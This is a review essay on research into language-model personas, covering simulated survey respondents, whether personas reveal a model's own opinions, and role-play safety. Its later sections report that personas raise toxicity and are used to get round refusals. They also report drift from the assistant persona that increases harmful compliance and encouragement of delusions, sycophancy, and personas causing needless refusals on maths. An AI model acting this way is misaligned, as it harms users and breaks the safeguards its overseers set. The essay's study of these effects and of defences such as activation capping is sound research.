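The second row shows what a researcher would get by drawing each answer independently from the real percentages for that question. Such respondents are incoherent, because their answers about abortion and religion are related only through the group they belong to. The language models did even worse, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the random answers used the real percentages and the models did not. After Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' totals, all six did better than independent answers, so the personas do reproduce some of the connections between real opinions.

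Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's models produced respondents close to common types of people and missed the unusual ones. On the election study, the other three models produced combinations of answers that were unusually far from any real person's. Adding personas improved the results only slowly. With 10,000 personas for each group, the three models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent answers scored 1.00. Showing a model all of a persona's earlier answers improved every score, as did using some of the larger models, but nothing matched the statistical model with correlations. The study did not test long life stories, which some researchers think are the most promising remedy.

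### Life stories written by base models

Kang, Moon and colleagues think other researchers have been using the wrong kind of model. A chatbot that plays a Republican is still an assistant, and they argue that its training has given it a uniform voice, often liberal, professional and cautious. A base model hasn't had that training and can continue text by many kinds of author. On this view, the failures described so far are evidence about the limits of telling an assistant to role-play, more than about what language models can simulate.

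Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had base models write the personas too. A base model received open-ended interview questions from an oral history project and wrote one person's answers, each building on the last. Base models easily drift off topic, and some inserted computer code or a music credit, so a second, tuned model rejected answers that contradicted the earlier story or clearly did not belong in an interview. With ten questions, the stories averaged about 2,100 words. The researchers produced about 40,000 of them, surveyed each persona's demographics, and matched the personas to participants in real studies. A base model then answered the survey questions as a continuation of the interview.

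They call a persona's binding "deep" if the persona answers as a member of the group would, and "shallow" if it answers as outsiders imagine a member would. To tell these apart, they chose questions on which members and outsiders are known to disagree. In a Pew survey, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, and each group rated its own party much more favourably. The table shows this difference, averaged over the two parties. All but the last simulation used the base model Mistral Small.

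| Respondents | Gap in ratings | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Demographics as a list of questions and answers | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "You are a Republican" and similar statements | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Short life stories from an earlier method | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Long interviews | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4o, with notes by simulated experts | 1.38 | 3.70 |

The base model came much closer to real partisans when given life stories than when given demographic labels, but the gap between its simulated partisans was still only about two-thirds of the real size. The best base model, Mixtral 8x22B, produced 80% of the real gap. GPT-4o came closest to the real average gap, but its personas were so alike that the gap was much too large relative to the variation between them.

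The other two tests concerned what partisans believe about each other. In one, respondents judged whether members of each party would undermine democracy to help their side. People expect this more of their opponents than of their own party, by a gap of about 0.42. Qwen2-72B came close with long interviews (0.38), but a plain list of demographics gave 0.33, so the interviews added little. In the third test, respondents guessed how the other party sees them. Real partisans exaggerate the other party's views of them. Llama 3.1 70B got the direction of this error wrong with demographic prompts but right with long interviews.

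On the third test, rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the distance from the human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, and longer stories produced more accurate answers than shorter ones. This suggests that the improvement comes partly from the details of the stories, not merely from adding text to the prompt.

The evidence that assistants are to blame is weaker. The GPT-4o condition differed in several ways at once. Simulated experts first analysed each story, and GPT-4o then predicted the persona's most likely answer, a request that will reduce variety in any model. A better test would give the same interview to the base and tuned versions of one model. The demographic prompts also did poorly in base models, so avoiding instruction tuning is not enough. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), by Grief-Albert and colleagues, provides more direct support. According to Suchecki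 and Florès, it found that base models came closer than their tuned versions to the answers in a Pew panel and better preserved differences between demographic groups.

Kang and colleagues' method might restore the variety within a group. But even if they are right, it could not predict what a particular participant thinks, because its characters are fictional and share only demographics with the people they stand for.

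### What makes a simulation count as evidence

Researchers often justify a simulation by showing that it reproduced an earlier result from human participants. Hullman and colleagues call this a heuristic approach and accept it for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run. They reject its use for confirming a hypothesis, because success on one set of questions does not rule out a systematic error on another.

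In 156 psychology and management experiments, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But where the human participants had shown no significant effect, the models produced one in up to 83% of cases. A researcher who looked only at the successful replications would miss these extra effects and conclude that the simulation was reliable.

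For confirmatory claims, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with real ones. For a simple average, the method can take this form:

estimate = h + w × (M − m)

Here h is the average answer of the real participants, m is the average simulated answer for those participants, M is the average simulated answer for a much larger sample, and w is a weight. Suppose 60% of 500 real participants favour a policy, while the model predicts 72% for those participants and 70% for a sample of 10,000 people. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 72), or 58%. The model's 12-point overestimate cancels out because it affects both M and m. This requires the 500 to be a random sample of the population that the 10,000 represent.

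Calibration protects against bias, but how much it improves precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals, even if the pollster only wants a total. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. Gemini's correlation of 0.28 in the European study would reduce the variance by about 8%, making a survey of 1,000 people as precise as one of about 1,085. The ordinary regression in that study had a correlation of 0.44, which would make the survey as precise as one of about 1,235, but it learned from thousands of real answers that a small survey would not have.

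### The Baltimore test

Simulations may be more useful before a survey than in place of one. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested whether personas could help choose questions for the Baltimore Area Survey. For each of 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's demographics and answers to 258 questions, then had it answer 22 questions new to the 2026 survey as that person. They registered the simulated answers in July 2026, before anyone had answered the real questions, so the model could not have seen the real answers in training.

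The test was whether the simulated answers put the questions in the same order as the real answers, for instance from the lowest average answer to the highest. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders match exactly. The last column compares two random halves of the 1,161 real respondents to show how reliable the human order is.

| Basis for ranking the questions | Simulation and real survey | Two halves of the real survey |
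|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation passed four of its six tests, failing on variance and ideology. The ideology failure is weak evidence against the simulation, because conservatives and liberals barely differed on these mostly local questions and even the human ranking was unreliable. The variance failure is more serious, because pretests are used partly to remove questions that nearly everyone answers alike, and the personas did poorly at identifying them. Further training on answers from the 2025 survey raised the correlation for variance to 0.44.

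A good ranking did not guarantee accurate answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated average was within 0.10 of the real one for 14 of the 22 questions, but some errors were large. The model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had. It also predicted that people walked a few times a week, when the real answer was closer to a few times a month.

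This is good evidence that personas can help rank draft questions, and it is free of the contamination that weakens most studies in this field. Two simple statistical methods using the 2025 answers predicted the average answer with correlations of only about 0.2. But the test covers 22 questions in one metropolitan area, and most researchers will not have 258 earlier answers from each respondent. The test also does not show whether people would understand the questions, which pretests with real participants can reveal.

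### Choosing an instruction for each use

A distribution prompt is better for estimating a total, preferably with real percentages from similar questions included. A researcher who can afford even a modest human sample should use it for the main estimate, with the simulation as a calibrated supplement. A forecast about one person is also better expressed as a set of probabilities, such as "There is a 60% chance that she agrees", because a persona's "I agree" leaves out the uncertainty.

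Comparing segments of a population is harder. Suchecki and Florès consider personas suitable for comparing broad segments, but in their own results Gemini roughly doubled the real differences between profiles on whether most people can be trusted. Distribution prompts don't reliably remove such exaggeration, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that both persona and distribution prompts often led models to pick the wrong segment as the most extreme. Either kind of prompt can suggest which groups to study, preferably on familiar disputes where models tend to get the direction of a difference right, but neither should be used to decide how large the difference is or which group a campaign should target.

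The Baltimore results support pretesting questions on personas with detailed survey histories. The study did not test a distribution prompt, which might rank questions as well at much lower cost. It might also estimate variance better, which was the personas' weakest area, because stated percentages usually preserve more disagreement than single answers. A researcher can easily run both methods and give human testers the questions where the results differ.

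Persona adoption is most clearly useful for simulating interaction, because a conversation needs speakers who respond to one another and stay in character, and a table of percentages can't provide them. To keep the personas from all giving the most likely reply, the software can choose among several replies with stated probabilities, or vary the prompt as Jang and colleagues do. Personas also need lasting differences from other members of their group, such as the issue-by-issue departures from party opinion that Bang and colleagues added. Long interviews might supply these differences more naturally, but Kang and colleagues tested survey answers, not conversations. Personas that match a survey still may not change their minds as real people do, so the researcher would need to compare them with records of real discussions.

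## What the two instructions reveal about the model's own opinions

A persona's answer can misrepresent real nurses or conservatives and still be informative about the model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its opinion on abortion and it declines to take sides. They then tell it to play a character who speaks freely, and treat the character's answer as the model's real opinion. Whether that inference is reasonable depends on what kind of statement the character's answer is.

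### Asserting, attributing and performing

A speaker can assert a view ("The voting age should be 16"), attribute one to other people ("Most teachers would say it should be 16"), or perform one in character, like an actor who plays a teacher and says "I'd lower it to 16."

Someone who asserts the view without holding it is insincere. Attributing it to teachers is a mistake if most of them disagree, whatever the speaker thinks about the voting age. The actor makes no claim about the voting age or teachers' opinions, though the performance may portray a teacher inaccurately.

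A model's answer to a bare question is an assertion. Its answer to a perspective-taking prompt is an attribution, which is still a sincere claim, but about the group. Its answer when told to adopt a persona is a performance. When the answer is a single letter from a multiple-choice list, all three look the same and can be told apart only by the prompt.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. The document defines a sincere assertion as "a genuine, first-person assertion of a claim as being true". An assertion is performative if the speaker and listener both know it does not directly express the speaker's own views. Only sincere assertions have to meet Anthropic's honesty rules, so Claude is not lying when it plays a role or writes a persuasive essay at a user's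 request.

Anthropic has no separate term for attribution, but it gives a similar example. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes clear that it is answering within that practice. Claude can likewise report what conservatives think without agreeing with them. The report is still a sincere claim about conservatives, so it should be as accurate and carefully hedged as any other factual claim.

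Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed on politics and to "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. Claude can keep an opinion to itself and still be honest, but Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

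OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its February 2025 rules, which include "Do not lie", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". All three are user-level rules, so a user's instructions can override them. Anthropic exempts performance from its honesty rules, while OpenAI lets the user suspend the rule against lying. Under either policy, a model can say things in character that it would not say as the default assistant.

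The two companies differ more in what they imply about the model's own views. Anthropic's wording allows that Claude may have political opinions it does not volunteer. According to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* (2025), OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from acting as if it had personal political opinions.

These documents describe how models are meant to behave, and models only partly follow them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its Spec as partly a description and partly a target. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average score of 84% for following Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 a score of 79% for following OpenAI's. Both models are now old, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a model follows its written rules.

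### The argument that a persona reveals hidden opinions

Rules against stating opinions can make people suspect that a model has opinions to withhold. The argument is that a model does have opinions on contested questions, but training has taught its default assistant not to state them. On this view, a persona removes the restraint without changing the opinions, so any opinion the model states in character is its own.

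Models have leanings that researchers can find without using a persona. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B controversial claims with no persona, and it tended to endorse the liberal ones and challenge the conservative ones. A leaning is less than an opinion, which should survive irrelevant changes to the question. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they would invest to preserve ecosystems. The same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for the amount in billions or trillions.

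Training may also make the assistant more reticent, since developers say they want this. But a refusal to take sides looks the same whether the model is withholding a settled view or has none, so reticence is not evidence of a hidden opinion.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a persona leaves the model's opinions unchanged. If it did, liberal and conservative personas would reveal the same opinion, but they usually give opposite ones. A character with no politics, such as an AI free of all restrictions, has associations too, so its answers may not be more revealing. People have written a lot of fiction about machines that finally say what they think, and a shocking answer may simply imitate that fiction.

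### Environmental attitudes with and without a role

Kunkel and colleagues' study shows how much answers change. They gave 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had taken in 2024. Seven questions measured emotional reactions (affect), such as worry about future generations, and ten measured beliefs (cognition), such as whether growth has natural limits. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most environmentally minded.

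When given no persona, 19 of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales, and only four scored below it on both. Most differences were modest, since 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average.

The researchers then tested three of the models with 11 identities. Six were professional roles, such as a chief financial officer (CFO) or an advocate at an environmental organisation. The other five were types of respondent the survey had identified in the German population, from "committed" to "populist opposition". The researchers worded each identity both as "You are a CFO", which is persona adoption, and as "I am a CFO", which only describes the user.

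The table gives results for the professional roles. The shift is the straight-line distance between a model's scores with and without the role, averaged over the six roles. For example, a model that moves about 1.4 points on each scale has a shift of 2.

| | Grok 4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift with "You are" | 2.03 | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| Average shift with "I am" | 1.63 | 0.74 | 1.93 |
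| Distance between the average "You are" and "I am" answers | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Kunkel and colleagues conclude from the last row that the choice between the two forms made the least difference to GPT-5.2. But that row compares averages over all the roles, so a rise in the activist's scores can cancel out a fall in the economic liberal's. GPT-5.2's answers moved 73% further with "You are" than with "I am".

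The "I am" results count more strongly against the hidden-opinion argument. The model has no character to play, so its answers should be its own, yet they moved by 0.74 to 1.93 points depending on who seemed to be asking. Claude's answers moved further than when it played the roles itself. Kunkel and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Another possible explanation is that the model is predicting the user's answer rather than flattering the user. Many of the survey's items are in the first person, such as one that begins "It worries me" and is about the state of the environment that future generations will inherit. After "I am a CFO", a model could reasonably take "me" to mean the CFO. Naming the user's job and then asking explicitly for the model's own view would help to separate the two explanations. So would a third-person question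 about a CFO, which the study did not include.

### Whether every persona is pulled towards the default

The hidden-opinion argument has a more careful version. No single persona reveals the model's opinion, but if all of them err in the direction of the default assistant's answer, that shared error could be the model's own contribution. Let t be a real group's average answer, d the default assistant's answer and a the persona's answer. A pull of strength λ gives

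a = t + λ(d − t)

If λ is 0, the persona matches the group, and if λ is 1, the persona has no effect. Suppose the default scores 8 on environmental concern and λ is 0.25. A group that really averages 4 will come out at 5, and one that averages 9 will come out at 8.75. A pull towards the default therefore makes groups look more alike.

Some results fit this pattern. When Kunkel and colleagues assigned the models to the two groups most opposed to environmental policy, affect scores fell but cognition scores did not always fall. Llama 3.1 8B seldom denied climate change, even when answering as a conservative Republican. Earlier work also found that models applied a character's values less faithfully when prompted in the second person, except when the character valued safety, which training had already emphasised.

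But the pull is not constant. In the experiment on cross-party animosity, GPT-4o's Republican persona cared less about the environment than real Republicans did, and its Democratic persona cared more than real Democrats did. Real Democrats cared more than real Republicans, so a pull toward a single default opinion can't explain both errors. Any such pull was weaker than the model's tendency to exaggerate the difference between the parties. A researcher who tried to infer GPT-4o's own opinion from the personas would have got a different answer from each.

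### How a persona changes relations between concepts

A model might answer as a persona while its own opinions stay fixed, as an actor can say a line without believing it. If so, its internal states might show this. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for changes inside eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They created personas with the instructions "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared these with an empty instruction and with "Respond as a helpful AI assistant".

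As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The researchers recorded the positions of 9,493 common words under each instruction. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between the two words in ten pairs of opposites. If two axes point in similar directions, the model represents the two concepts as related.

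In Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), while words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" under the conservative persona (0.79). The helpful-assistant instruction produced only a weak correlation (0.21).

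The personas also changed the associations of words other than the parties' names. Under the conservative persona, "hard" became more closely associated with "good" and "strong", while under the liberal persona, "collective" became associated with both. The differences between the two personas were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between two simple language models that the researchers had trained, one on liberal text and the other on conservative text, with an average correlation of 0.64.

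That text came from partisan news outlets, political podcasts and campaign emails, whose authors are far more political than ordinary voters. The match therefore supports the view that personas draw on partisan writing, and it could help explain why simulated voters resemble activists. It does not show that the models represent how most Democrats or Republicans think.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell from the model's internal state whether a statement was true. They used statements about uncontroversial facts and gave the model no persona during training. On new statements of this kind, the classifiers were 94% to 99% accurate. They stayed accurate when the model adopted a persona, except that one type of classifier fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

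On 360 contested claims, the readings depended on the persona. For claims that liberals usually endorse, one classifier gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three types of classifier. The shift was even clearer with similar classifiers for morality. For actions that conservatives usually approve of, the median probability that the action was acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

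So these classifiers detect no fixed verdict on contested questions beneath the role the model is playing. But they may not measure belief. A classifier trained on plain facts could be detecting what the current speaker would call true, which is the same as the truth for geography but not for politics. The model might still represent its own verdict somewhere these classifiers do not measure.

### Whether personas share preferences

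Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied a model's choices instead of its claims. They repeatedly offered Google's Gemma 3 27B a choice between two tasks, such as solving a maths problem and writing a short story, and recorded which one it chose. They used these choices to score how much the model preferred each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the scores from the model's internal state. When the model acted as its default assistant, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with those tasks' scores.

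They applied the same probe to six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character called Damien Kross. For every persona, the probe predicted preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did, which suggests that it had learned more than what the assistant likes. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's and 0.24 with the probe's predictions. The latter correlation is still weak, explaining about 6% of the variance.

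Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the shared signal affects behaviour. The researchers strengthened it on one task and weakened it on the other while the model was choosing. On average across the six personas, this moved the chance of choosing the strengthened task from about 5% to about 95%. The same change could make the evil character choose a harmless task, so the signal is not simply an instruction to stay in character.

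The personas seem to share part of the mechanism for marking a task as desirable, but they use it to mark different tasks, so the overlap would not help someone infer the assistant's own preferences from a persona's answers. Gilg and colleagues also tested whether one underlying agent plays every persona. If that agent resembled the default assistant, probes trained on other personas should have leaned towards the assistant's preferences, but they leaned mainly towards those of the persona they were trained on. Once the researchers accounted for this, the assistant had no special influence, and the mathematician had slightly more.

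When the researchers fine-tuned another model, Qwen 3.5 122B, to be a sadist, however, they found almost no transfer between the sadist and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Fine-tuning alone may not explain the lack of transfer, because fine-tuned characters in Llama 3.1 8B did share some of the signal. Larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate.

Most of this work concerned tasks, but one test used political statements adapted from OpinionQA. In Qwen, telling the model it was a Democrat or a Republican changed which side's statements the probe scored higher. In Gemma, the Democratic prompt produced a large difference and the Republican prompt almost none. That asymmetry could reflect a pull towards a liberal default, but it appeared in only one of the two models.

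Neither study compared adopting a persona with predicting one. Kozlowski and colleagues always told the model to "respond as" someone, and Gilg and colleagues created their personas by describing them as "you" or by fine-tuning. A prompt such as "What would a conservative Republican say?" might reorganise the same concepts just as much. The changes would then come from representing a conservative's views, whether or not the model speaks as one. If prediction left the default relations between concepts unchanged, attributing a view to someone would differ internally from answering as that person.

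### What each answer is evidence of

An answer to the bare question is the best evidence of the default assistant's opinion, but only if it is stable. A researcher should check whether the answer changes with the wording, the order of the options, any units, or what the user has said about themselves. If the answer stays the same, "this model favours a carbon tax when asked directly" is a fair description of the model's behaviour. Otherwise, the model has no settled opinion that this method can detect.

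A perspective-taking answer is evidence of what the model has learned about a group. If a model predicts that 70% of teachers support a carbon tax, that doesn't show that the model itself favors the tax. Its errors might reveal something about its own leanings if its estimates for many different groups were all off in the direction of its default answer, but a researcher would need real survey results to detect this.

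An answer in character shows what the model can produce and how it portrays that kind of person. It is weak evidence about real members of the group and weaker evidence about the model's own view, because a different character would have given a different answer. If a chatbot says it supports a policy while playing an unrestricted AI, a report should attribute that support to the role rather than say the chatbot "admitted" it.

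## Role-play safety

A novelist who wants to know how a cult leader justifies himself can ask a chatbot to explain the leader's reasoning or to speak as the leader. The explanation seems safer. The argument for preferring it makes three claims:

- Adopting a persona changes a model's conduct in ways that go beyond the opinion the user asked for.
- A model that describes a viewpoint keeps its own voice, meaning that of the default assistant.
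- Readers can tell a view that the model attributes to someone else from a view that it endorses.

None of the studies discussed here tests this argument directly. A direct test would involve giving a model the same viewpoint and the same risky request, asking it either to describe the viewpoint or to adopt it, and comparing the harm in the replies. Most of the studies compare a model given a persona with one given none, which can show that adopting a viewpoint carries a risk but not that describing it avoids that risk.

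### Toxic replies

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT 90 personas, including dictators, journalists, athletes and bare descriptions such as "a bad person". They asked it about subjects such as countries, religions and professions, mostly with prompts like "Say something bad about" followed by the subject. Software scored the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score from several replies to the same prompt. They also measured how often the model answered hostile requests instead of declining.

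| Persona | Average toxicity | Hostile requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The most toxic personas scored about six times as high as the default assistant. Much of this increase comes from the model following instructions, since the prompt asked for something bad and the persona "a bad person" indicated the tone. The milder personas are better evidence of an unrequested change. The persona "a normal person", which doesn't suggest hostility, nearly tripled the share of hostile requests that the model answered, although the replies were hardly more toxic.

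*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the personas and prompts for four newer Chinese models and collected more than 1.4 million replies. Unpleasant personas made all four models more toxic, but by very different amounts. Hunyuan's toxicity typically stayed within 1.3 times its default level, while Qwen reached about 9 times its default with a "hateful" persona and DeepSeek more than 10 times with a "nasty" one.

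Ernie scored more than 40 times its default when it was told to play a "dreadful" person and asked to say something good about a group. That ratio exaggerates the change, because Ernie's default replies scored close to zero, and a dreadful person might well answer a request for praise with an insult. Hunyuan also refused most often, which suggests that a developer's safeguards can contain much of the effect.

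### Worse reasoning

Maths problems are a cleaner test of whether a persona causes unrequested changes, because their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", and tested them on 24 sets of questions about mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 was over 35% less accurate when answering as a physically disabled person than as "a human". In 58% of its errors with the disabled persona, it declined to answer, citing limits it assumed the persona had.

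When the researchers asked directly whether disabled people are worse at maths, the same model rejected the idea. This is the closest evidence here to a comparison between speaking about a group and speaking as a member. But the direct question has a well-known acceptable answer, and answering it doesn't require predicting how a disabled person would solve a particular problem. A prediction prompt might bring out the same stereotype. One of the persona instructions also told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages it to guess how able the persona is.

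The bias affected 80% of the personas in that version of ChatGPT-3.5, meaning that accuracy fell significantly on at least one set of questions. In GPT-4 Turbo it affected 42%. Later evidence is mixed:

- *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) covered versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Personas changed reasoning scores most at 7 billion parameters and hardly at all at 14 billion.
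- *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, often lowered performance even in the largest models it tested.
- *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave three models a questionnaire about beliefs on gender and sex, and found almost no differences between personas. The choice of model mattered more.

The last result is only partly reassuring because it comes from a questionnaire, which measures only stated beliefs, while the 2023 bias appeared in how well the models solved problems. None of these studies repeats the 2023 experiment on a leading model from 2026.

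### How far personas move moral judgments

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much 100 personas changed the answers of 15 models to a 30-item moral questionnaire. Each model rated every item from 0 to 5, ten times as each persona. The researchers separated two kinds of variation.

Moral robustness is about consistency within a persona. If σ is the standard deviation of a persona's ten ratings on one question, then

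robustness = 1 / (average σ over all personas and questions)

Moral susceptibility is about differences between personas. If τ is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings on one question, then

susceptibility = average τ over all questions

A model that always answers 1 as a banker and always answers 5 as a priest is perfectly robust and highly susceptible.

| Model | Robustness | Average σ, in points | Susceptibility, in points |
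|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Robustness differed about 33-fold between the most and least robust models, while susceptibility differed only 1.6-fold. The two were almost uncorrelated across the 15 models (−0.03), so Claude's consistency does not mean it resisted the personas. Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, because a model's developer accounted for nearly all the variation in robustness. This is plausible, but developers also differ in many other ways.

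A persona that left every moral judgment unchanged would be useless, so "susceptibility" is not necessarily a defect. Real people who fit the 100 descriptions would disagree too, and without their answers nobody can tell how much change between personas is too much. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the chance variation between answers. A survey simulation needs more variety than a chatbot, where high robustness may be welcome.

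All these shifts are in opinions the prompt asked for, so they aren't evidence of changed conduct. The study also didn't include a prompt asking what each person would answer. Such a prompt might have moved the ratings just as far, since Yuan and colleagues found larger shifts for several moral values with third-person wording.

### Drifting away from the default assistant

Anthropic's research on persona vectors, published in 2025, offers a way to observe changes in a model's character from the inside. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. Researchers average the model's internal activations over replies that show the trait, do the same for replies that don't, and subtract:

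persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor how strongly the vector is present while a model writes. Similar monitors may be less reliable when a model plays a character, since Kozlowski and colleagues found that political personas biased classifiers for truth and morality.

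In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that indicates whether the model is still acting as the assistant, which a vector for one trait does not. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and as the default assistant. They defined the axis as the average activation for the assistant minus the average for the roles. Reviewers and consultants are near the assistant end, while bards, ghosts and hermits are far from it.

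They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, without telling the target models to play any role. The targets stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-style conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They moved furthest when the user pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked them to write in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress.

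The model's drift may mostly be a reaction to what the user has just written, rather than a slow loss of character. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. However, the model's earlier replies also influence what the user writes.

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant matters for safety by giving each model a role and a harmless question, then a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore explained 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful replies than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

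This supports the claim that adopting a role changes how a model behaves, because the role came before the harmful request and was unrelated to it. It also weakens the case for asking for a description instead, because in some of the simulated conversations a model encouraged a user's delusions or withdrawal from other people without being asked to play a character.

### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues propose a remedy called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from the assistant. If h is the model's activation at some layer, v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis, then

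h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, a position of 3 rises to 5 and a position of 7 stays the same. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

People have used role-play to get round models' refusals. On 1,100 test prompts of this kind, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, while scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence showed little or no decline. When the researchers replayed the conversations in which models had encouraged delusions or isolation, the capped models expressed more doubt and suggested contact with other people.

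The cap still left about two-fifths of the harmful replies. The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse. None of the benchmarks measured the quality of role-play, which a method that keeps a model close to its assistant persona would be most likely to harm. A capped Qwen would still take on a role, but it is unclear whether it could play a ghost convincingly. Only people with access to a model's internals can apply the cap, and the researchers tested it on open models much less capable than the leading ones.

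### Personas that fade

A persona can also drift back towards the assistant. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and tested them at intervals during conversations of more than 100 rounds. At the start, the characters complied with more harmful requests than the default assistant did and also refused more harmless ones.

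As the conversations went on, the characters refused more of the harmful requests and also came to resemble the default assistant in other ways, such as personality and word choice. They became like the default assistant faster when users gave them ordinary tasks than when the conversation was about the characters themselves. But in conversations about the characters, refusals of harmless requests also rose. For example, after 102 rounds as Juno MacGuff, the teenager from the film *Juno*, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address.

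These findings are consistent with those of Lu and colleagues, who assigned no role in their long conversations and found that only some topics moved models away from the assistant persona. Ordinary tasks seem to move a model towards that persona wherever it starts. An assigned role may therefore be riskiest at the beginning, though a user who keeps the conversation on the character could prolong the risk.

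### Whether a describer keeps its own voice

The same work gives some support to the idea that a model stays closer to the assistant when it explains than when it performs. Technical questions and other bounded tasks kept models near the assistant end of the axis. In one conversation, Qwen played a corrupt information broker. It moved away from the assistant end when the user asked about the broker's background, and back toward it when the user asked for explanations. But those explanations were about subjects such as how to research an investment, and a model that explains a cult leader's reasoning at length might behave differently.

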